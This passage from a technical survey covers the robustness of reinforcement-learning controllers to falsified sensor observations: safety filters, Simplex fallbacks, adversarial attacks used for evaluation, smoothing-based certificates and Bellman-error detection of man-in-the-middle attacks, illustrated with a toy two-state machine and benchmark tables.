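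The secure filter uses eight measurements and assumes that at most one is false. It leaves out each measurement in turn and checks whether any one drone path fits the recent history of the other seven, within the sensor noise. Each path that fits gives a plausible current state, and the filter permits only commands that are safe in all of these states. If no such command exists, it sets the velocity to zero. The drone stayed inside the square under all the attacks. However, the second set of readings in the flight tests was a copy of the first, so the tests did not cover two independent sensor systems or physical spoofing.

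Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities instead of duplicate sensors. They estimate a range for each perception error rate from labelled data, track all the beliefs that these ranges allow, and permit an action only if it is probably safe under all of them. Suppose the display always shows Cool for a cool machine and shows Cool for a hot one between 1% and 5% of the time, and the two states are equally likely beforehand. After a reading of Cool, the probability that the machine is cool is at least 95.2%, so a filter with a 95% threshold permits running fast. If an adversary makes the display always read Cool, the true probability is only 50%. The guarantee holds only while the error rates stay within the estimated ranges, so the method suits ordinary perception errors better than deliberate spoofing. The full method also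 becomes too slow for large models.

### A fallback policy

A fallback design called the Simplex architecture pairs the learned agent with a simple, well-tested controller and a monitor that switches to that controller when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

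The Simplex design protects against faults in the learned agent, but does not by itself protect against false observations. In the version that *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes, both controllers receive the sensor data. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient control systems, notes that Simplex does not address sensor spoofing. Fault-tolerant designs assume that their components will not all fail together, but a malicious attack can break this assumption (*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, 2022). *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to make shared failures less likely. A second algorithm that reads the same data would not be enough against a spoofed sensor.

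A fallback can fail because its controller is unsafe or because the system never switches to it. For the machine, always running slow is safe in both states and needs no observation, but the monitor will never switch to it if the display is stuck on Cool. Few systems also have an action that is safe in every state. For example, stopping is safe for a drone over an empty field but not for a car on a railway crossing.

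The table compares versions of all three protections on a machine that starts in Cool and whose display always reads Cool. The agent runs the machine fast whenever it sees Cool. The separate thermometer must be out of the adversary's reach.

| Protection | Depends on the false display? | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin: training to a limit of 0 | Yes, through the agent | 20 | 9 |
| Filter that blocks fast when the display shows Hot | Yes | 20 | 9 |
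| Filter that blocks fast after every fast step | No | 10.53 | 0 |
| Permanent switch to slow when the display shows Hot | Yes, through the monitor | 20 | 9 |
| Permanent switch to slow when a separate thermometer reads Hot | No | 10.1 | 0 |

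## Testing, certifying and monitoring the trained controller

Testing a trained controller means searching for falsifications that reduce its return. The lowest return found is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a more damaging attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound, a value that the return provably cannot fall below. A monitor is needed to detect an attack in progress, because neither tests nor certificates do that.

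### Attacks that look one step ahead

Many standard attacks choose each false observation separately. Some choose the observation that changes the agent's action most, and others choose the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such attacks don't account for how falsifications compound along a run, unlike errors in classifying single images.

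On the two-state machine, both attacks act like the short-sighted adversary described earlier. They show Hot whenever the machine is Cool, because this makes the agent run slow, which has a slightly lower Q-value. The machine stays Cool, and the agent still earns 10. An evaluator who tried only these attacks would conclude that false observations reduce the return by 5%, when the true worst case is −88. The Q-value is misleading because it is calculated as if the attack stopped after the current step and the agent then behaved optimally.

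*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid. The best route to a reward and the worst route to a penalty leave the same square in the same direction, so an attack that changes the agent's action there protects the agent from the penalty. Choosing when to attack does not always help an adversary that cannot also choose which wrong action to induce.

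Their own attack first trains a separate policy on the agent's reward with its sign reversed, which finds the worst behaviour the system allows. At each step of the test, it then searches for a permitted observation that makes the agent act as much like this policy as possible.

A learned adversary is the more direct approach. Zhang and colleagues used one for training in 2021, but an evaluator can also use one as a test by keeping the agent fixed and training only the adversary. The adversary needs access to the true state and the reward, but not to the agent's network or gradients. Attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so a perfect learner with unlimited training would find the exact worst case.

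Qiaoben and colleagues compared these attacks on ordinary PPO agents. The observation radius was 0.07 for Hopper and 0.15 for the others.

| Attack | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,861 | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 |
| Random noise | 5,528 | 2,850 | 4,275 | 5,336 |
| Largest change of action | 1,648 | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 |
| Lowest action value, from robust estimates | 413 | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 |
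| Learned adversary | −493 | 637 | 880 | −658 |
| Two stages | −841 | 112 | −30 | −315 |

Random noise is nearly useless as a test. No attack is the strongest on all four robots. For example, the attack on action values almost stops Ant but barely affects Hopper. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and use the lowest result for each agent.

A learned adversary may do little damage because it was poorly trained. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), the type of adversary used by Zhang and colleagues did not become effective on Atari games within the training time allowed, because it has to choose a shift for every pixel. A different design, PA-AD, became effective in the same number of steps. It learns only which way to push the agent's action, then uses a gradient calculation to find pixel changes that push it that way.

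### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack can also fail because the defence disrupts the attack's calculations without making the agent robust. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found this with smoothed agents, which choose an action for each of many noisy copies of an observation and take the most frequent one. Earlier evaluations had used an ordinary gradient attack, which calculates its gradient at the noise-free observation. An adapted attack adds the same kind of noise before calculating the gradient, so it targets the inputs that the network receives.

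They ran both attacks on smoothed agents that they had trained themselves, with a radius of 0.05 per pixel.

| Game | No attack | Ordinary gradient attack | Adapted gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The Freeway agent loses at least 81% of its score, though the ordinary test shows a loss of only 6%. But adapting the attack made no significant difference for smoothed PPO agents on robot tasks, so an evaluator can't tell in advance how much adapting the attack will matter.

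*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* recounts that early robust training methods also did not withstand stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a Walker2d agent trained with the penalty on action changes. Its return was at least 3,668 under five earlier attacks but only 2,908 under a learned adversary.

### What an evaluator should report

Results are hard to interpret or compare without the following details:

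- **The observation radius and how it is measured.** Zhang and colleagues attacked Walker2d at a radius of 0.05, while Qiaoben and colleagues used 0.15 on the same published agents. For images, a limit per pixel differs greatly from a limit on the total length of the change. Shifting all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 gives a total length of 0.33.
- **What the adversary knows and how hard it tried.** This includes access to the true state, the network and the defence, the length of the adversary's training, and the number of settings tried. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of adversaries against each agent.
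- **The number of trained agents and test runs.** Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested the median of their 21 agents on 50 runs.
- **The spread and the worst runs, as well as the mean with and without an attack.** If four runs in five earn 4,500 and the fifth earns nothing, the mean is 3,600, which looks like moderate damage.

Fifty runs are too few to establish safety. If none crashes, the crash rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a crash. Picking the most harmful of hundreds of adversaries on the same 50 runs also slightly exaggerates the damage, because some adversaries look strong by chance. Re-measuring the damage on fresh runs with the chosen adversary corrects for this.

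### Certifying actions and short-term safety

The convex relaxation used in robust training can also certify a decision. Suppose the calculated range of the network's values, over all observations within the radius, is 4.1 to 5.0 for braking and 2.0 to 3.7 for driving on. The ranges do not overlap, so no permitted falsification can stop the agent from braking. If they overlapped, the certificate would fail, but the agent might still be robust, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones.

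An early method for certifying safety came from Wu and colleagues in 2022. Their driving agent first estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image and then chooses an action based on those positions. The method starts from a known state and works as follows:

1. Calculate the range of positions that the agent could infer from any image within the radius.
2. Calculate a range for the value of each action over those positions. Keep every action whose highest possible value reaches the best of the lowest possible values.
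3. Simulate each of these actions from the true state, and repeat the procedure at the states they lead to, up to 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, increase the radius and start again. Otherwise, return the last radius that passed.

The returned radius is never too large, provided the calculated ranges are valid. The search is feasible because most falsifications cannot change most actions. At a horizon of 10 steps, it explored less than 0.01% of all possible action sequences. Agents without robust training got no useful certificate, so the method cannot replace robust training. The method also requires a deterministic system that the designer can simulate from any state, and it gives no guarantee beyond the search horizon.

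### Certifying by random noise

Smoothing gives a certificate without any analysis of the network. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every reading and takes the most frequent action. If the adversary moves the observation by a total length ρ, the cloud of noisy observations moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud heavily when ρ is small. An action with probability p₁ before the attack therefore keeps a probability of at least

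Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ρ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By the same argument, the runner-up can rise from p₂ to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ρ/σ). The order cannot change while ρ is below the point where the two expressions are equal, which is the certified radius

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the radius is 0.23, which is less than the 0.33 needed to cover a shift of 1/255 at every pixel of an 84 × 84 image.

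More noise would extend the radius, but agents that have never trained with noise perform badly when it is added. When Sun, Gao and Weng added smoothing to an agent trained with RADIAL, its average normalised score on three Atari games fell from 0.93 to 0.31 even without an attack. A second network, trained to remove the noise, restored the score to 0.93. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05, the agent with this second network scored 0.74 under the adapted gradient attack, while the unsmoothed RADIAL agent scored 0.21 under the ordinary gradient attack.

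The certificate also depends on how the agent combines its noisy evaluations. An earlier method averaged Q-values instead of counting votes, so calculating its certificate requires their full range. In an example by Sun and colleagues, two actions with average values of 3 and −3 have a certified radius of 0.086 if all values lie between −3.5 and 3.5, but only 0.007 if they lie between −10 and 10. An evaluator who estimates the range from a few runs may miss extreme values and certify too large a radius.

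### From single steps to the whole return

Suppose an episode has H steps and a return between 0 and G, and a permitted falsification can change the agent's action with probability at most q per step. Pair each attacked run with an unattacked run that has the same random draws. The two are identical until the first changed action, and the probability that no action changes is at least (1 − q)^H. The expected loss is therefore at most

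G [1 − (1 − q)^H].

If every action has a certificate, q is zero and the return stays the same. With q = 1%, the return could fall by up to 10% of G over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. The bound grows quickly because it assumes the first changed action could ruin the rest of the run.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is often far too cautious. In Pong, the agent's actions hardly matter while the ball is moving away from its paddle, yet a single uncertified action there would void a certificate based on every step. They certify the return directly. If the smoothed agent's return reaches some threshold with probability p when nobody attacks, it does so under attack with probability at least

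Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all falsifications in the episode.

The formula resembles the one for a single observation, but the proof is harder. The adversary can see how the agent's noise affected earlier steps and adapt to it, so the attacked observations no longer form a shifted normal distribution. Even so, Kumar and colleagues prove that, for the purpose of the bound, the worst adversary uses its whole budget on one reading at the first step. They also construct a task and policy for which the bound is exact.

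If the adversary can add a perturbation of length ρ at every step, B is ρ√H. The next table uses ρ = 0.1σ and p = 99%. In the step-by-step column, the shifted noise changes the action with probability at most 4% per step.

| Steps | B/σ | Guaranteed probability, step by step | Guaranteed probability, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 66% | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 400 | 2 | None | 63% |
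| 1,600 | 4 | None | 5% |

The direct certificate lasts much longer but still wears out, because an adversary with more steps has a larger total budget.

The evaluator can certify an average score by adding up the guaranteed probabilities of scoring at least one point, at least two points and so on. In Pong and the pole-balancing task CartPole, Kumar and colleagues' guaranteed averages exceeded the scores that undefended agents achieved under attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained tighter limits at larger budgets, especially in Freeway. The difference between the two methods shrank with more smoothing noise.

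### Lower bounds for risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises them,

(1/β) log E[e^(βX)],

where X is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.1, a certain return of 10 is worth 10, but an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth only 5.7.

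One method considers every distribution of runs within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one, a set that includes all the distributions the adversary can cause. It finds the lowest value over this larger set by solving a convex problem with two unknowns, and estimates that lowest value from simulated runs with 99% confidence.

The certified bounds also depended on the β used in training. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they rose as the training value went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8, whether the final evaluation was risk-neutral or used a β of −0.2, −0.4 or −0.6. CartPole and a maintenance task, in which a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, showed a similar pattern. In the maintenance task, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a falsified reading is less likely to change its decision. At β = −0.8 it repairs too early, and the cost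 of unnecessary repairs outweighs the benefit.

In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the adversary's budget ranged up to 1. If the budget limits the sum of all shifts, the statistical distance is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.997 at 0.3, where 1 is the maximum, so over most of the range the certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return. At large budgets, the advantage of risk-averse training probably reflects a policy's worst possible return more than its resistance to false observations. The method also assumes that the adversary acts only at the first step, which Kumar and colleagues' theorem supports for a total budget.

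### The Bellman error as an alarm

A learned Q-function contains a prediction for every step. Before the agent takes action a in state s, it expects Q̂(s, a). Afterwards it has received r and can expect γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′). The difference

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)

is the temporal difference from Q-learning with its sign reversed. If Q̂ is accurate and the feedback is true, chance makes d vary from visit to visit, but its average at each state–action pair is close to zero. An average that stays away from zero means that the system no longer behaves as it did during training. The system itself may have changed, or someone may be falsifying the feedback.

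Rani and Franceschetti turned this into a test called Bellman Deviation Detection in 2023. In the version in their 2026 paper, *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, an adversary first watches the system and estimates its transition probabilities as P̂. It then takes over the connection, controls the real system however it likes, and sends the agent states generated from P̂. The reward depends on the reported transition.

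The detector works as follows:

1. At every step, calculate d and add it to the record of the current state–action pair.
2. Average the values for each pair and ignore pairs with too few visits.
3. Declare a breach if the largest average, in absolute value, exceeds (1 + γ)ē.

Here ē is an upper limit on the error of any learned Q-value. Under true feedback, these errors shift the average of d by at most ē + γē, which happens when Q̂(s, a) is off by ē and the next value is off by ē in the opposite direction. This bound explains the threshold.

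Under attack, the average contains an additional term, the value drift

φ(s, a) = Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)].

It measures how much the adversary's modelling error matters for the return. The agent's own value errors can hide up to (1 + γ)ē of this drift, and the remainder must still exceed the threshold. Detection is therefore certain in the long run if the smallest drift over all pairs satisfies

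|φ| > 2(1 + γ)ē.

Under this condition, the probability of detecting the attack tends to 1 and the probability of a false alarm tends to 0 as the agent collects more feedback. The agent must know the values better than the adversary knows the transitions, which Rani and Franceschetti call an information advantage. They use the smallest drift because the agent's policy might visit only the pair with that drift. If the agent keeps visiting a pair with a large drift, that pair is enough to detect the attack.

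### The alarm on the machine

Suppose the agent has learned Q* exactly, sees Cool and runs fast. The value it expects is 10.526.

| Feedback | Reported reward | Reported next state | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | Hot | 0 |
| Display stuck on Cool, reward calculated from the display | 2 | Cool | −0.947 |
| Display stuck on Cool, true reward from a machine that is already Hot | −10 | Cool | 11.053 |
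| Display stuck on Cool, reward chosen to match the values | 1.053 | Cool | 0 |

The second row fits Rani and Franceschetti's setting, with an adversary who wrongly believes that running fast leaves the machine Cool. The drift is 0.947, so the condition becomes 0.947 > 3.8ē and the learned values must be accurate to within 0.249.

The theorem covers only the long run, so the evaluator must work out how many observations are enough. Suppose ē = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the rewards. The absolute value of the average is then at most 0.19 under true feedback and at least 0.757 under the attack. After 112 visits, a threshold of 0.474, halfway between these bounds, is three standard errors from each. With the original threshold of 0.19, noise could cause false alarms because the average under true feedback may lie right at the threshold.

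An intermittent attack is harder to detect because the drift shrinks to νφ when the adversary interferes only a fraction ν of the time. At ν = 10%, the values would have to be accurate to within 0.025. The theorem still holds if the attack starts late, since a finite honest period eventually stops mattering in the average, but detection can take much longer. After 10,000 honest visits, even an agent with perfect values needs another 10,000 under attack before the average passes 0.474. Averaging over only the last few hundred visits avoids this delay.

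The test cannot detect the attack in the last row of the table, in which an adversary who knows the agent's values and can set both the reward and the state makes d zero at every step. A separate check on the average reward would detect the drop from 2 to 1.053. But no check on the feedback would expose an adversary who simulates the machine perfectly and reports Cool, Hot, Cool, Hot with the right rewards while the real machine overheats. The adversary needs to see each of this machine's transitions only once to simulate it.

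In random systems it takes longer. The adversary's drift shrinks as 1/√t_b after t_b observed steps, and the agent's value error shrinks at the same rate with its own training time. To stay ahead, the agent needs a training time proportional to

t_b (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³.

The factor after t_b is 3,610 at γ = 0.9 and about four million at γ = 0.99, not counting unknown constants. These values are for the most efficient model-free methods known, and ordinary Q-learning scales worse by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). It could therefore be impractical to deal with an adversary that has years of recorded traffic in tasks with long horizons.

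Rani and Franceschetti tested the detector on a random walk with 11 states and three actions. As predicted, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was nearly a straight line in the two training times. But the discount factor γ was only 0.4, so the test did not cover the long horizons where the method is most demanding.

### Values learned from tampered data

The guarantee assumes that the learned values are close to Q*, and tampering during training can break that assumption. Suppose the reward for running slow in Cool always appeared to be 2 instead of 1 during training, so the agent learned a value of 20 for that action. While the falsification continues, d is 20 − 2 − 18 = 0 and the alarm stays silent. If the adversary stops, d becomes 20 − 1 − 18 = 1 and the alarm sounds, even though the feedback is now true.

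If the designer knows that falsification during training is at most Δ per step, the method can still work with a higher threshold, because the falsification adds at most Δ/(1 − γ) to ē. In the stuck-display example, a Δ of 0.025 is enough to remove the guarantee. It is safer to measure the average of d on a trusted run before deployment.

Such a run is also the practical way to set the threshold for a neural network, because we usually cannot bound the network's largest value error. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks to future work. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues describes detectors for images and robot paths that check the observations themselves, for example for motion that is not smooth from one frame to the next. These can complement the Bellman error, which cannot reveal a false state that has the same value as the true one.

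Rani and Franceschetti also mention active checks. If the controller adds a small secret signal to its commands, it can detect a replayed recording because the recording does not respond to the signal. After an alarm, the system still needs a fallback policy that does not rely on the suspect sensor.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Rani and Franceschetti cite real incidents, including the Stuxnet malware at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and attacks on the Ukrainian power grid, a German steel mill and an Australian sewage system. These cases show that attackers can reach industrial control systems and do physical damage. But they involved conventional controllers, so they don't show how often anyone interferes with learned ones or how well the defences would work.

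The closest evidence for learned controllers comes from laboratory tests such as Fan and colleagues' attack on a small wheeled robot, in which the researchers knew exactly when each attack took place. An operator in the field would have to distinguish an attack from a worn sensor or a change in the system, and could not do so from a rising Bellman error alone.
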